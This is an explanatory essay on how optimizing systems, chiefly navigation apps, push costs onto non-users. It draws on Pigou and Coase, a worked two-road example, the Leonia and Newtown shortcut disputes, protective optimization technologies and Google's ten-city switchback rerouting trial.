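# Accounting for harms to people who do not use an optimizing system

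## Why an optimizing system can push costs onto people who do not use it

An optimizing system is software that searches for the option that scores best on an objective its developer has chosen, such as the shortest travel time or the largest share of tasks completed. Route planners work this way, and so does much of machine learning. Developers judge these systems mostly by what they do for their users, but the systems can also harm people who never use them, such as families on a side street that an app has turned into a shortcut, neighbors of a power source that feeds a data center, and people whose likeness appears in a generated image. Economists have studied such harms for more than a century, usually with smoke or traffic as the example, and computer scientists have recently borrowed their tools.

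A non-user is a person affected by a system who has not chosen to use it and has no agreement with its developer. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis* (Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan, 2025) defines an externality as a cost or benefit that results from one person's decision and falls on another who had no say in it. Users can bear externalities too. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (Bellenguez, Brauner and colleagues, 2025) points out that the driver who enjoys a faster route today may later be the local taxpayer who loses out.

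An optimization update is a change, such as a better congestion forecast or a retrained model, meant to raise a system's score on its chosen objective. Developers decide on updates one at a time, so they can ask of each one whether it would harm people who do not use the system.

### How the score can rise while outsiders lose

Navigation apps can harm people who do not use them without the harm appearing in the developer's data. Bellenguez and colleagues describe how the apps gather traffic data from their users' own devices, which works only if a great many people use them. Designers learn to start from "use cases", descriptions of what a person does with the software, and for these apps that person is a driver or a passenger. Someone who only lives on the shortcut sends no location data and rates no journeys. When the app sends drivers down that street to save each of them a minute or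 two, every number the developer collects can improve, but none of them measures the noise or the danger outside a school.

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Rethinking Optimization*, describe this through the objective function, the formula that the software is designed to maximize or minimize. Internal stakeholders set the goals and constraints that go into it. The results also affect external stakeholders, but the formula has no term for them.

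The computer scientists Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018) give a formal version in *POTs*. They imagine a provider that wants to benefit society as well as itself. Let B be the true benefit to everyone the system affects, and B̂ the provider's model of that benefit. The provider picks the settings θ\* that maximize B̂. With full knowledge, it would have picked other settings, θ°. The externality is the gap B(θ\*) − B(θ°), and a negative gap means harm. If the provider knows only what its users want, B̂ leaves out non-users, and that omission can cause harm without any bug or ill will. Real providers may also lack the means or the incentive to prevent this harm. Kulynych and colleagues doubt that Waze, a navigation app built on reports and location data from its users, would have the means to account for the peculiarities of every street, even if it knew them all.

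### Two roads

An example with invented numbers shows the gap. Each morning 1,000 drivers cross a town. If x of them take the highway, each of their trips takes 10 + x/50 minutes. The other y drivers take a side street, where each trip takes 18 + y/50 minutes. The noise, fumes and danger from each car on the side street harm the residents, as a group, by the equivalent of 16 minutes. The table gives daily totals in minutes for four ways of dividing the traffic.

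| Division of traffic | Cars on street (y) | Drivers' time | Residents' harm | Full cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street empty | 0 | 30,000 | 0 | 30,000 |
| Best for everyone | 200 | 25,200 | 3,200 | 28,400 |
| Each driver picks the faster road | 300 | 24,000 | 4,800 | 28,800 |
| Best for drivers as a group | 400 | 23,600 | 6,400 | 30,000 |

With 300 cars on the street, both roads take 24 minutes and nobody gains by switching. Transport researchers call this the user equilibrium. Drivers as a group could do better, because a driver who joins the highway slows everyone else on it and ignores that delay when choosing. An app with enough users could cut the average trip from 24 minutes to 23.6 by sending another 100 cars down the street. The highway would then take 22 minutes and the street 26.

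Suppose a developer ships that change as an update. The developer's own measure improves by 400 minutes a day, but the residents lose a further 1,600. The full cost rises to 30,000 minutes, the same as if no car used the street, because residents now lose as much time in the mornings as drivers save by taking the shortcut, 6,400 minutes.

Some non-users gain. A driver without the app who stays on the highway crosses town in 22 minutes, compared with 30 when no traffic uses the street. An honest account has to include this positive externality, but it cannot assume that one exists in every case. Kulynych and colleagues note that heavy use of such apps can worsen congestion for all drivers.

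How much of the residents' 6,400 minutes the developer caused depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the system or the update. If 300 drivers had already found the street by themselves and were using it, the update added 100 cars and 1,600 minutes of harm. If nobody would have known of the street without the app, the app caused all 6,400 minutes, though its latest update caused only 1,600 of them. Showing how much of an observed harm a particular system or update caused is called attribution. Counting cars on the street is not enough to do this, because roadworks on the highway or a rival app could have sent some of the same cars.

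### Why the answer turns on the 16 minutes

The figure of 16 minutes is the marginal damage, the harm done by one more car. Everything hangs on it. With y cars on the street, the drivers' total time is 30,000 − 32y + y²/25 minutes. The first car to leave the highway therefore saves about 32 minutes: 12 for its own driver and 20 spread over those who stay behind. Each further car saves 0.08 of a minute less than the one before. Traffic should move to the street until the saving from one more car equals the harm that the car does there. Writing h for the harm per car, the best number is

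y = 400 − 12.5h

and zero once h reaches 32. If the cars did no harm, 400 would be right. At 8 minutes the answer is 300, which happens to be where drivers end up by themselves, so there would be nothing to correct. At 16 it is 200. At 32 or more the town should keep the street free of through traffic altogether.

A rough estimate of harm to non-users is much better than none, because a small error in h causes a much smaller loss than a large one. As long as the true and assumed values both lie between 0 and 32 minutes, the loss is 6.25 times the square of the error. If the true value is 16 minutes, a developer that assumes 12 wastes 100 minutes a day, while one that leaves the residents out, and so in effect assumes zero, wastes 1,600. Kulynych and colleagues derive a similar pattern for a broad class of benefit functions, with the externality growing roughly as the square of the provider's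 error.

Boyles and colleagues prove that when travel times rise linearly with traffic, as they do here, drivers who choose their own routes spend at most a third more total time than under the best possible assignment. In the example, they spend less than 2 percent more. The proof covers only drivers' time, and residents' harm has no such limit. If each car on the street did residents 100 minutes of harm, drivers' time and residents' harm would total 54,000 minutes under free choice, compared with 30,000 if the street were empty.

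### What belongs in the harm

Some losses to outsiders are not losses to society as a whole. If the shortcut moves customers from a filling station on the highway to one on the side street, the second owner gains the money that the first loses. But when a resident loses sleep, nobody else gains that sleep, so society loses too.

In *The Economics of Welfare* (first published 1920), the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou argued that new inventions should not be charged with the fall in value of the old machinery they displace, because whatever the old producers lose through lower prices, their customers gain. He called the opposing view, held by some writers, a fallacy. It implied that a railway should have compensated the canals, and that a town with its own gasworks could fairly hold back electric light. In 1913, the American economist Allyn Young had made a related point against Pigou's own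 earlier work. *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls* (McDonald, 2013) recounts Young's objection that a higher price for land uses up no resources and merely moves purchasing power from one person to another.

The distinction also helps prevent double counting. If noise lowers the value of houses on the street, the fall in price largely reflects the harm from the noise, so an assessor should count either the noise or the fall in price, not both.

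The argument, however, concerns totals, which do not show who loses. The harms of optimizing systems that Kulynych and colleagues list include changes to rents and the make-up of neighborhoods caused by home-sharing platforms such as Airbnb. A higher rent is a transfer from tenant to landlord in Pigou's accounting, and only such things as the cost of a forced move count as a loss to society. This does not fully describe the harm to a tenant who has to leave. Price effects matter for fairness even where they cancel in the sum, so it is sensible to record them in a separate column.

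### Charge the cause, or bargain

In Pigou's standard case, person A provides a paid service to B and in doing so harms others, who cannot make A compensate them. His examples include factory smoke and motor cars that wear out the roads. A better contract between A and B does not help, because the injured people are not parties to it. The same holds for an app's terms of service, which residents never sign. Pigou concluded that the state could correct this with a tax on the harmful activity, and cited the British petrol duty and motor-car license, whose proceeds went to the roads.

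In the example, charging only the cars on the street, at 16 minutes' worth of money each, would be a mistake, even though that charge might seem right. A trip by the street would then take the equivalent of at least 34 minutes, counting both time and money, while the highway takes at most 30. Nobody would use the street, and full cost would return to 30,000.

The error is to ignore the delay that highway drivers also cause others without being charged for it. The general rule in Boyles and colleagues sets each driver's charge equal to the delay that driver causes others, which is the number of cars on the road multiplied by the extra time one more car adds for each. At the best division, with 800 cars on the highway and 200 on the street, the highway charge is 800/50 = 16 minutes. The street charge is 200/50 = 4 minutes plus 16 for the residents, or 20 minutes. Travel time plus the charge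 is then 42 minutes on both routes, so traffic stays at the best division. Only the difference between the charges affects which route drivers choose, so a charge of 4 minutes on the street and none on the highway would work as well, provided that the same 1,000 people still drive.

Pigou seems to have seen the danger. His own two-road example, which McDonald reprints, ends with the warning that the difference in tax "must be rightly chosen". He had meant the example to prove a claim about industries with rising costs, and dropped it after the American economist Frank Knight showed in 1924 that it failed. Knight argued that a private owner of the crowded road would set the efficient toll without a tax. Transport economists revived the model in the 1950s to analyze congestion. Knight's argument works for delays among drivers, because they are the owner's customers, but it gives the owner no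 reason to charge for noise that disturbs people who don't use the road.

Coase (1960) attacked this whole approach in *The Problem of Social Cost*, arguing that asking how to restrain A from harming B overlooks the harm that restraint does to A. He saw harm as reciprocal and thought the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm. In one of his cases, a confectioner's machinery disturbs a doctor next door, and the choice is between more sweets and more medical care. In the example, closing the street to the 300 cars that use it by free choice would do more harm than it prevents, because residents would save 4,800 minutes and drivers would lose 6,000.

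Coase went on to argue that if bargaining cost nothing, the parties would reach the best outcome whichever of them held the legal right. Suppose the residents have the right to close the street. Opening it to 200 cars is worth 4,800 minutes to the drivers and does 3,200 minutes of harm to the residents, so both sides gain if the drivers pay the residents an amount worth between the two. If the drivers instead have the right to use the street as they like, 300 cars use it. Cutting that to 200 would lose the drivers 1,200 minutes and spare the residents 1,600, so the residents could pay the drivers to make the cut. Either way, the street ends up with 200 cars. The legal right still determines who pays whom, but Coase set questions of equity aside.

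Coase also thought costless bargaining very unrealistic. People have to find one another, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. In the second case, a deal would save only 400 minutes in total, or 24 seconds per driver, which is too little to get a thousand strangers to organize. Without bargaining, the starting rule decides the result. The full cost is 30,000 minutes under a right to close the street and 28,800 under a right to drive on it. The right to drive gives the better result only while the harm per car stays below 20 minutes. For nuisances such as smoke that affect large numbers of people, Coase accepted that government regulation might do better than the market, but he added that doing nothing is sometimes cheapest.

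His argument is strongest as a warning against assuming that the newcomer must always stop. As a practical remedy, it suits disputes between two neighbors. Like smoke pollution, most harms to non-users of a widely used system involve many people on each side who do not know one another and often cannot tell what caused the harm.

### Three tasks

Both answers assume that somebody has already noticed the harm and knows its size. Finding the harm and estimating its size involves the same three tasks in every case, from the dispute over shortcuts in Leonia, New Jersey, to the release of new AI models.

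In the example, the developer's records contain only travel times, so detecting harm to non-users requires evidence from other sources, such as a traffic count on the street, a noise meter, or a channel for residents' complaints.

Measuring the harm means finding out how large it is and how much of it the system caused. This requires a value for h, like those economists have long estimated for pollution, and a defensible estimate of what would have happened without the system.

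Answering for harm means stopping it, repairing it, compensating people for it or explaining it, whether by choice or under law. Nokhiz and colleagues suggest doing this inside the software, by adding the harm to the objective with a penalty weight. In the two-road town, that would mean minimizing drivers' time plus 16y, which gives 200 cars. Remedies from outside the software include tolls, closures and speed bumps, but these risk displacement, which means moving the harm to another place or group. Bellenguez and colleagues warn that when towns alter their roads to deter the apps, the traffic may move to the next neighborhood, where someone has to detect and measure the harm again.

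## Leonia, New Jersey, and the dispute over navigation apps

Leonia is a borough of about 9,200 people in New Jersey, roughly two miles from the George Washington Bridge into New York City. Commuters had cut through it for years to reach the bridge, but by 2017 residents were complaining that navigation apps had made the traffic much worse. In January 2018 the borough closed about 60 side streets to outsiders at rush hour. The legal dispute lasted more than four years. In the end the state refused to approve the closures, partly because it concluded that drivers leaving the highways to cut through Leonia did not explain the borough's rush-hour traffic.

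### Sixty closed streets

One resident sometimes needed 10 to 15 minutes to back out of her driveway, according to KGOU's *New Jersey Town Restricts Streets From Commuters To Stop Waze Traffic Nightmare*. Borough officials also worried about distracted drivers on streets where children walk to school.

The council adopted the closures on December 4, 2017, as trial judge Bariso recounts in *Rosa v. Borough of Leonia* (2018). In January it set a penalty of $200 or up to 15 days in jail. Starting January 22, only residents, who hung yellow tags in their cars, and people with a destination in the borough could use the closed streets from 6 to 10 in the morning and from 4 to 9 in the evening, seven days a week. Three main roads stayed open to everyone.

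The borough also wanted the closures to appear in the apps. Mayor Judah Zeigler told KGOU that the companies could remove Leonia's streets from their routing only if the borough restricted access to them. Police chief Thomas Rowe then persuaded the companies to enter the restrictions, and the local news site Daily Voice reported that this worked. A month into the closures, the police had issued no fines. The local reporter Olohan wrote in *Leonia road closures called 'legally invalid'* that Cheryl Rosenberg, a councilwoman in neighboring Englewood, believed the signs and police stops were mainly a way to get the apps to show the streets as closed.

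The apps dropped the streets at about the same time as the signs went up, so a fall in traffic would not by itself show that the apps had been sending it. On the first day, a resident told the Associated Press that there were fewer cars, but she could not tell whether drivers were just worried about tickets. If the companies had changed their maps a few weeks before the borough put up its signs, traffic counts in between could have separated the two effects.

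### Four years in court

Jacqueline Rosa, a lawyer from nearby Edgewater who drove through Leonia to work, sued on January 30, 2018. In March the state attorney general told the borough that its closures were invalid, and in June the state Department of Transportation joined the case. Judge Bariso declared the ordinances void on August 30 because Leonia had never obtained approval from the state transportation commissioner. State law requires that approval for any local traffic rule that affects a state road, and many of the closed streets met Grand Avenue, a state highway.

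Leonia argued that a traffic study might find no effect on Grand Avenue. But under state regulations, any traffic rule at a state highway intersection or within 500 feet of a state highway counts as an impact, so the judge did not need to know how the closures had affected traffic.

The borough passed revised ordinances on September 17, this time after notifying its neighbors, and put the streets that meet state highways in a separate ordinance to submit for approval. It also asked Bariso to reconsider his ruling or suspend it in the meantime. He refused in October, writing that Leonia's residents suffered "no tangible harm" apart from sitting in more traffic, and that the closures would do more harm to the many drivers who passed through. He counted only the residents' delays and left out danger and noise. Leonia was partly to blame, because it had argued about procedure in its request and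 had not described any harm.

The commissioner then rejected the revised ordinances without examining the borough's data, relying on a 1955 attorney general's opinion that towns had no power to ban through traffic. In March 2020 the New Jersey Appellate Division overturned that decision in *In re Leonia Borough Ordinance Numbers 2018-15, 2018-14, and 2018-17* (2020). The judges held that the commissioner had to study the evidence the law requires a town to submit, which includes its engineer's certification and, where appropriate, data on traffic, crashes and speeds. They did not decide whether the closures should be approved.

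The commissioner refused again on October 8, 2020, in an 18-page decision. The New Jersey Appellate Division upheld the refusal on April 29, 2022, in *In re Borough of Leonia Ordinance Numbers 2018-14, 2018-15, and 2018-17*.

### What each side's evidence could show

Anyone who blames an app for traffic on a side street has to show that the cars are there, that they are passing through, and that their drivers would have taken another route without the app. Leonia submitted a statement from its police chief, three years of traffic counts and a traffic study from 1998.

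The counts could show how busy the streets were, but not where the drivers came from or why they had chosen Leonia. Rowe told AP that more than 2,000 vehicles often passed through the borough from just one of three exits off Interstate 95. That figure was more useful, but it still did not show how many of those drivers would have taken the shortcut without an app.

The 1998 study was older than the apps. It could help to show that Leonia had a long-standing problem with through traffic, but that made it harder to blame the apps. The study would have been most useful as a baseline for a new count on the same streets. The comparison would have shown how much traffic had grown, although two decades of other changes could explain part of any growth. The commissioner objected that, after the case came back from the appeals court, the borough still relied on the old study and again failed to provide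 its engineer's certification.

The commissioner said the state's own traffic counts showed that Leonia's complicated peak-hour patterns were "not attributable to cut-through traffic exiting the highways" and using local streets to reach the bridge. Counts alone can rarely support such a conclusion, because a road counter records a commuter from the interstate and a resident driving to work in the same way. Investigators can tell them apart by matching license plates at the highway exit and near the bridge, or by checking whether traffic on the exit ramps and the side streets rises and falls together. The judges did not describe the department's method or say when and where it counted.

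The courts also did not decide for themselves what had caused the traffic. New Jersey courts defer to an agency's expertise and ask only whether the record contains substantial evidence for its findings. The commissioner also had grounds for refusal that did not depend on the cause of the traffic, including a long-standing state ban on closing streets to through traffic and a finding that the restrictions would create new traffic problems and hazards.

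The state's finding covers only drivers who left a highway. An Englewood resident who follows an app down a side street in Leonia has not left a highway, so the apps could still have changed traffic in the borough in ways the finding does not address.

Both sides may also have been right about different days. Zeigler often said that traffic rose from 4,000 vehicles to 12,000 when there was trouble at the bridge. The figures are shaky, since Olohan's report *Controversial move to ban bridge traffic draws rebuke* gives them as daily traffic on a single road, while the interview with KGOU gives them as all cars entering the borough at rush hour. In both versions, though, the mayor was comparing bad days with ordinary ones. Leonia may have had mostly local traffic in a normal rush hour and a surge of diverted drivers whenever the bridge jammed. If so, closing the streets for nine hours every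 day was a poor fit for the problem.

The companies that ran the apps probably had the best evidence on whether the apps were responsible. Their records could have shown how often, and on which days, each app proposed a route through Leonia. Neither appeal ruling mentions such data. KGOU quoted Waze as saying that the challenge of spreading congestion over big and small roads existed long before GPS apps, and as applauding Leonia for taking steps to manage it.

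### The traffic next door

Residents of Englewood, which borders Leonia, complained within weeks. Angelina Rivera, who lived on a street at the boundary, wrote to the city that her travel times had doubled and that four nearby roads had become busier, as Olohan reported in *Concerns over Leonia road closures*. Leonia's own merchants marched on borough hall to protest lost business. In March 2018 Englewood hired a lawyer to challenge the closures.

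Zeigler went to Englewood's council on February 20 to answer the complaints. He said the aim had always been to move traffic to the main roads, not to reduce it. He also said the borough of Fort Lee seemed "happy" with less traffic on its streets and that two other neighbors had no issues. Nobody had notified the neighboring mayors beforehand, even though state law requires a town to give notice before adopting a traffic rule that affects roads in a neighboring town.

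The evidence of displacement had much the same weakness as Leonia's evidence against the apps. Englewood's residents described what they had experienced, but Olohan cites no traffic counts from before and after the closures. Some of the residents' losses came directly from the ordinance, so showing them did not require traffic counts. Rivera told the council that Leonia's police had stopped and questioned her three times, and that she risked a $200 ticket for turning right on her own street.

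Moving traffic can still be worthwhile if each car does less damage on its new route. Zeigler argued that a main road with shops and traffic lights may cope with another hundred cars better than a narrow street of houses. To test this, Leonia would have needed traffic counts and an estimate of the harm per car on both kinds of road, including those in Englewood. Rosa pointed out that the benefit also shrinks as other towns copy the idea. If every town did the same, she said, every driver would need a highway to get anywhere. Nearby Weehawken had already followed with similar restrictions.

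### A better comparison in Newtown

Hall Lane in Newtown, Connecticut, is a steep road between 10 and 13.5 feet wide, close to Interstate 84. In Communications of the ACM's *You Can Get There From Here*, police chief David Kullgren said that the road carried 125 to 150 vehicles on a typical day and that apps sent about 600 drivers down it whenever there was a delay on the interstate. At least three heavy vehicles got stuck there and had to wait for a tow.

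The police also counted traffic for a week in July. The Newtown Bee's *Hall Lane To Get Signage, Possible One-Way* gives the results:

| Day | Vehicles on Hall Lane |
|---|---|
| Monday | 300 |
| Tuesday (accident backed up Interstate 84) | 1,100 |
| Wednesday | 500 |
| Thursday | 400 |
| Friday | 554 |
| Saturday | 155 |
| Sunday | 67 |

The other four weekdays averaged about 440 vehicles, so the lane carried about 660 extra on the day of the accident, for a total of two and a half times the usual traffic. This comparison is stronger evidence than a simple count because the ordinary days provide an estimate of what traffic would have been without the accident. The accident was unrelated to Hall Lane, and the lane and its residents were the same all week, so the jam on the interstate is the obvious explanation for the jump. Official detours are an unlikely source of the extra cars, since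 the state's plan for diverting interstate traffic uses only state roads.

The comparison does not show how many drivers would have found the lane without an app. Some drivers know the area, and people looked for ways around accidents before smartphones existed. To tell these drivers apart from those who followed an app, researchers would need a count from a similar accident before the apps became common, or an experiment that changes the app's routes, such as Google's ten-city rerouting trial.

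A comparison that treats ordinary days as normal also counts none of the cut-through traffic on those days as harm. The chief's typical figure of 125 to 150 vehicles is close to the Saturday count and well below the count for any weekday. The Newtown Bee's *Hall Lane Residents Feel Traffic Pressure From 84 Backups* reports that the lane had only about 12 residents, so most of the several hundred vehicles on an ordinary weekday were probably passing through. Some of their drivers may have been following apps around routine congestion. One accident in one week is also weak evidence of how much traffic the next one would add.

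Newtown handled displacement more carefully than Leonia had. Before choosing a remedy, its police commission asked for traffic counts on nearby roads, which would give the town a baseline if Hall Lane's traffic moved there. Residents were divided about making the lane one-way. One man warned that cars could only go down the hill in snow or ice, so his parents might not be able to get out. The commission started with signs, but the town later made the lane one-way. Kullgren told Communications of the ACM that this had stopped the problem and that neighboring streets had not been affected yet. A state legislator introduced a bill to stop apps from diverting heavy traffic onto local roads.

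### How residents act from outside

Residents often have no effective way to complain to an app's developer. *Southfield homeowner says GPS apps are sending drivers across his front lawn* (Kast and Oldani, November 2026) reports on a Michigan man who could not get the problem to stop even though he knew the cause. The cause should be easier to identify there than in Leonia, because few drivers would mistake a private lawn for a road unless something had directed them to it.

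Some people try to mislead the apps. Timothy Connor of Takoma Park, Maryland, was fed up with drivers avoiding repairs on a nearby street, so he became a "Waze impostor" and reported accidents that had not happened (Brasuell, 2016, *Waze vs. Residential Neighborhoods*). Because Waze relies on its users' reports, a false one can make a clear street look blocked. But it can also send drivers down someone else's street, and it makes the app less reliable for everyone.

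Others want to actually slow traffic on the streets. Olohan reported in *Street fight moves back to court room* that Rosa, who had sued Leonia, suggested speed bumps, four-way stops and one-way streets as less punitive than closures. Kelcie Ralph, a planning researcher at Rutgers University, gave similar advice in *Leonia's ban on commuter traffic along local roads* (2018), saying that apps will not suggest a town's streets if the town makes them slow enough. Berkeley, California, put giant flowerpots in intersections for the same purpose. These measures don't depend on the developer's goodwill, because the app picks up the longer travel times from its own users. However, residents have to drive on the slower streets too.

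In *Traffic jam by GPS*, Schade, Savino and colleagues (2024) tried to find out which countermeasures work. They screened 3,052 news articles published between 2010 and 2023 and kept 90 that each described a separate incident and linked it to navigation technology. Most came from Britain and the United States. They sorted the harms into eight kinds: congestion, heavy trucks on unsuitable roads, broken traffic laws, daily inconvenience, fears about safety, damage to roads and property, pollution, and accidents. Congestion was the most common, appearing in 34 articles, and 9 described accidents.

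Local governments succeeded with 19 of the 26 measures they tried, while residents succeeded with 1 of 6. (The paper gives the governments' success rate as 59 percent, but 19 out of 26 is 73 percent.) Both groups tried to have streets removed from an app, but only the governments succeeded. These numbers are small and come from press reports, and a measure that looks successful on one street may have moved the traffic to another.

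Developers can use the review to learn what kinds of harm to look for, but it cannot show how much harm the apps cause. Schade and colleagues left out stories about shortcut traffic that did not mention navigation technology, so every article they collected blamed the technology. They also warn that heavy coverage of Leonia may have skewed the sample.

### Protective optimization technologies

Kulynych and colleagues have proposed a more systematic version of these tactics, which they call protective optimization technologies (POTs). People harmed by an optimizing system can use these tools from outside, without the provider's cooperation, to change the system's inputs and thereby its behavior.

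Their proposal grew out of a critique of fairness methods, which adjust an algorithm to meet some standard of equal treatment, such as equal error rates for different groups. An algorithm can meet such a standard and still do harm. Software that distributes police patrols evenly between neighborhoods may hurt minorities if encounters with the police are more dangerous for them. A system that allocates unsafe housing fairly still leaves everyone in unsafe housing. The methods also work only if the provider is willing and able to apply them. They offer very little to people who live along a shortcut, since the app makes no decision about those people that could be fair or unfair.

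In the formal version, x stands for the inputs the system receives from the world and U for the provider's gain. The provider chooses the settings θ\* that maximize U for whatever inputs it receives. The people affected choose changed inputs x′, knowing that the provider will respond. They want the cost of the change, C(x → x′), to be small and their benefit, B(θ\*), to be large.

Kulynych and colleagues modeled Leonia's roads as a network of 251 junctions and 661 segments, each with an estimated travel time. They assumed that Waze sends drivers through town whenever that is faster than staying on the highway. In the model, the town can slow traffic on any segment, for example with speed bumps or lower limits, at a cost that rises with the segment's length. A solver finds the cheapest set of segments to slow so that no route through town is faster than the highway.

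Crossing Leonia takes 4 minutes in the model, so without changes the app starts routing drivers through the town when highway traffic slows to about 31 miles per hour. If the town can make each road segment take up to 25 percent longer, the app keeps its users on the highway until traffic there slows to 26 miles per hour. With increases of up to 75 percent, the threshold falls to 19. In Lieusaint, a larger French town with the same complaint, the 75 percent option lowers the threshold from 16 miles per hour to under 10. These changes also lengthen residents' own trips, more so in Lieusaint than in Leonia.

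The researchers did not test the plan on real streets, and they acknowledge that it fails when highway traffic stops, because any moving route is then faster. This is a serious limitation for Leonia, where the mayor said the worst days were those when the bridge jammed.

They also accept that the cars they keep out of one town will probably go through another. Their formula does not count harm to the next town, because the benefit B equals 1 if the app sends nobody through the first town and 0 if it sends anyone. They criticize the objectives of service providers for the same omission. In their second case study, people take out and repay loans to retrain a bank's credit-scoring model. Ten such loans reduced wrongful refusals in a disadvantaged group by nine, but led the simulated bank to approve more loans that borrowers would not repay.

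Kulynych and colleagues reply that shifting a harm can be justified if it does less damage in its new place or is easier to deal with there. They add that the people harmed know the harm better than the provider does and may have no other way to respond. This is a fair defense of a town that nobody will listen to, but it is weaker once several towns adopt such tools. The researchers themselves warn that those with the most knowledge and money are likely to have the most effective tools. The traffic may then end up with the neighbors least able to keep it out. Towns could avoid this by planning together and including one another's streets in the calculation. Michael Cohen, the councilman for the part of Englewood next to Leonia, made a similar request in 2018, when he called the traffic a regional issue that needed a regional solution.

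## Google's ten-city rerouting trial and simulations of Italian cities

Leonia and Newtown could count cars, but they could not turn off the navigation apps to see which cars would go away. An app's developer can come closer to that, because it can change the routes its app suggests on some days and not on others. Google did this in ten American cities, and its researchers published the results in Nature Cities in June 2026. The trial is good evidence of how one app's routing affects everyone who drives, but the researchers reported on speeds and fuel, and nothing about people who live beside the roads that took the extra cars. Simulations can explore cases that no road trial can, such as a city where nobody has an app, but their results depend heavily on how the modelers think drivers without apps behave.

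### Why a test on random users fails

Developers usually test an update by giving it to a random half of their users and comparing the two halves. This works for the color of a button, which affects only the users who see it. Rerouting some drivers changes traffic for others, so the same test does not work for roads.

Suppose 1,000 drivers with the same app take a crowded highway each morning, and each trip lasts 30 minutes. The developer gives 500 of them an update that moves 50 to another road, where the trip also takes 30 minutes. With fewer cars, the highway trip now takes 29 minutes. The drivers with the update average 29.1 minutes, because 50 of them are on the slower road, while the comparison group averages 29. In the test, the update appears to make trips six seconds longer, although it saves drivers 950 minutes a day in total. The test also leaves out the people who live along the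 other road, who now have 50 more cars going past.

Statisticians call this problem interference. In *Estimating Treatment and Spillover Effects with the Ego-Cluster Experimental Design*, Liu, Hu and Zhang (2026) define it as occurring when one unit's outcome also depends on the treatment that connected units receive, and they warn that methods which ignore it can give biased estimates. They address it by grouping each chosen unit with its neighbors and randomizing whole clusters. On a road network, though, a driver's neighbors include everyone who shares any stretch of the route, and those drivers share other roads with still more people, so the natural cluster for traffic is something like a whole city.

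### How a switchback test works

In a switchback test, the developer picks an area large enough to contain most of the effects and divides the test period into blocks, such as days. Everyone in the area gets the new version in some blocks and the old version in the others. The developer measures the same outcomes in every block and compares the two versions' averages, allowing for factors such as the weather and the day of the week.

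This design suits the study of non-users because they are exposed to the update on treatment days, and control days provide the counterfactual. On a treatment day, a driver without the app shares the road with the rerouted cars, and a resident hears them go by.

The main weakness of switching versions over time is carryover, in which a past treatment keeps affecting later outcomes. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) addresses this problem. If a developer switched versions every hour, a queue that formed under the old routes could still be blocking the road under the new ones. Using longer blocks or dropping the first part of each block helps, but either leaves less to compare. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) notes that these experiments can produce many observations from only a few independent treatment assignments. Six months contain about 130 weekdays,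 so a developer that switches daily gets about 130 assignments per city, even if it records millions of trips.

Carryover can also distort results more seriously than spillover between areas. In the simulations in *Design-Aware Variance Reduction for Switchback Experiments* (2026), spillover pulled the estimated effect toward zero but never reversed its sign, while strong carryover could make a beneficial change look harmful, or a harmful one look beneficial.

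Recurring patterns and other changes made at the same time also matter, according to *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024). Daily switching handles weekly traffic patterns well because a week has an odd number of days. If the two versions strictly alternate, each Monday gets a different version from the Monday before.

### What Google changed and what happened

*The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes how the researchers chose about 100 road segments in each city, all with a history of bottlenecks or heavy peak demand. On treatment days, Google Maps rated routes through these segments as worse than they really were, so it preferred other routes with similar travel times and road types. For six months, Google Maps alternated daily between the new and normal routing across each whole city. Under 2 percent of observed trips got a different recommendation.

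Before Google's trial, Alexandre Bayen, a Berkeley engineer who later co-authored the paper on it, suggested in Route Fifty's *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps* (2018) that apps should deliberately spread drivers over different routes. The article described research in which the apps' benefits to both users and non-users could disappear as more drivers got the apps. Bayen's plan called for rival apps to work together, which seemed unlikely, but Google's trial suggests that one large app can have a measurable effect by itself.

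The researchers analyzed the data with a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates an effect for each city and hour together with the pattern they share. Where the data for one city or hour are thin, the model leans on the others. These are the median changes:

| Outcome | Change under the new routing |
|---|---|
| Speed on targeted segments | up about 2% |
| Fuel consumption rate on targeted segments | down 0.5% to 1.0% |
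| Speed on all affected segments | up about 0.35% |
| Speed on all affected segments, morning and afternoon peaks | up about 0.5% |

Interia's *Mapy Google celowo kierowały na objazdy. Zaskakujący test w miastach*, a Polish news report, says gains on the targeted segments varied by city, with about 4.6 percent in Los Angeles and 3.3 percent in Atlanta. It also reports that the average trip time fell by about 0.7 percent, or 13 seconds on a half-hour drive. In San Francisco, the app moved some drivers from the US 101 highway to Interstate 280. Drivers who stayed on US 101 saved tens of seconds, and those who moved lost almost no time.

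These gains are small, but the change that produced them was also small. A road close to its capacity slows down sharply with each extra car, so removing a few cars helps everyone still on it.

The figures for all affected segments are the most useful for judging whether the trial moved congestion to other roads, because they include the roads that received traffic. If the trial had only moved the jams, similar losses elsewhere would have offset the gains on the targeted segments, and overall speeds would not have risen. Traffic could still have slowed on some of the receiving roads despite the positive median, and Arora and Kreidieh describe the results across all affected segments as more diffuse.

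### Two figures for the carbon saved

Arora and Kreidieh estimate potential savings of thousands of tons of carbon dioxide equivalent per city per year. The news site SFGate, as quoted in Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026), gave a figure of about 1,000 metric tons a year and compared this to the emissions of about 200 vehicles.

SFGate's figure of 1,000 tons could be for each city or for all ten combined. Google's figure is at least twice as large if SFGate meant each city, and at least 20 times as large if it meant the total, which averages 100 tons per city. SFGate's comparison works out at five tons per vehicle, roughly what an American car emits in a year, so a misprint seems unlikely. Neither account shows the calculation, and the gap remains unexplained.

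Both figures also come from extrapolating a small change in fuel use to a full year. They hold only if smoother traffic does not attract more driving.

### The people beside the road

Arora and Kreidieh conclude that users and non-users of navigation apps share the benefits. By non-users they mean other drivers, and for them the claim is reasonable, since a car without the app also moves faster on a clearer road. The claim does not cover residents, and Arora and Kreidieh report no results on noise, crashes or the pollution people breathe along the roads that received traffic.

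In Atlanta, the new routing moved cars from a central highway to a larger number of roads, mostly around the edge of the region, and traffic rose slightly on each. Arora and Kreidieh write that these outlying roads kept higher average speeds and lower overall emissions even with more vehicles. When a road's traffic grows by 1 percent, its total emissions fall only if the average car emits at least about 1 percent less. That is possible when the increase is tiny, but they give no figures for individual roads.

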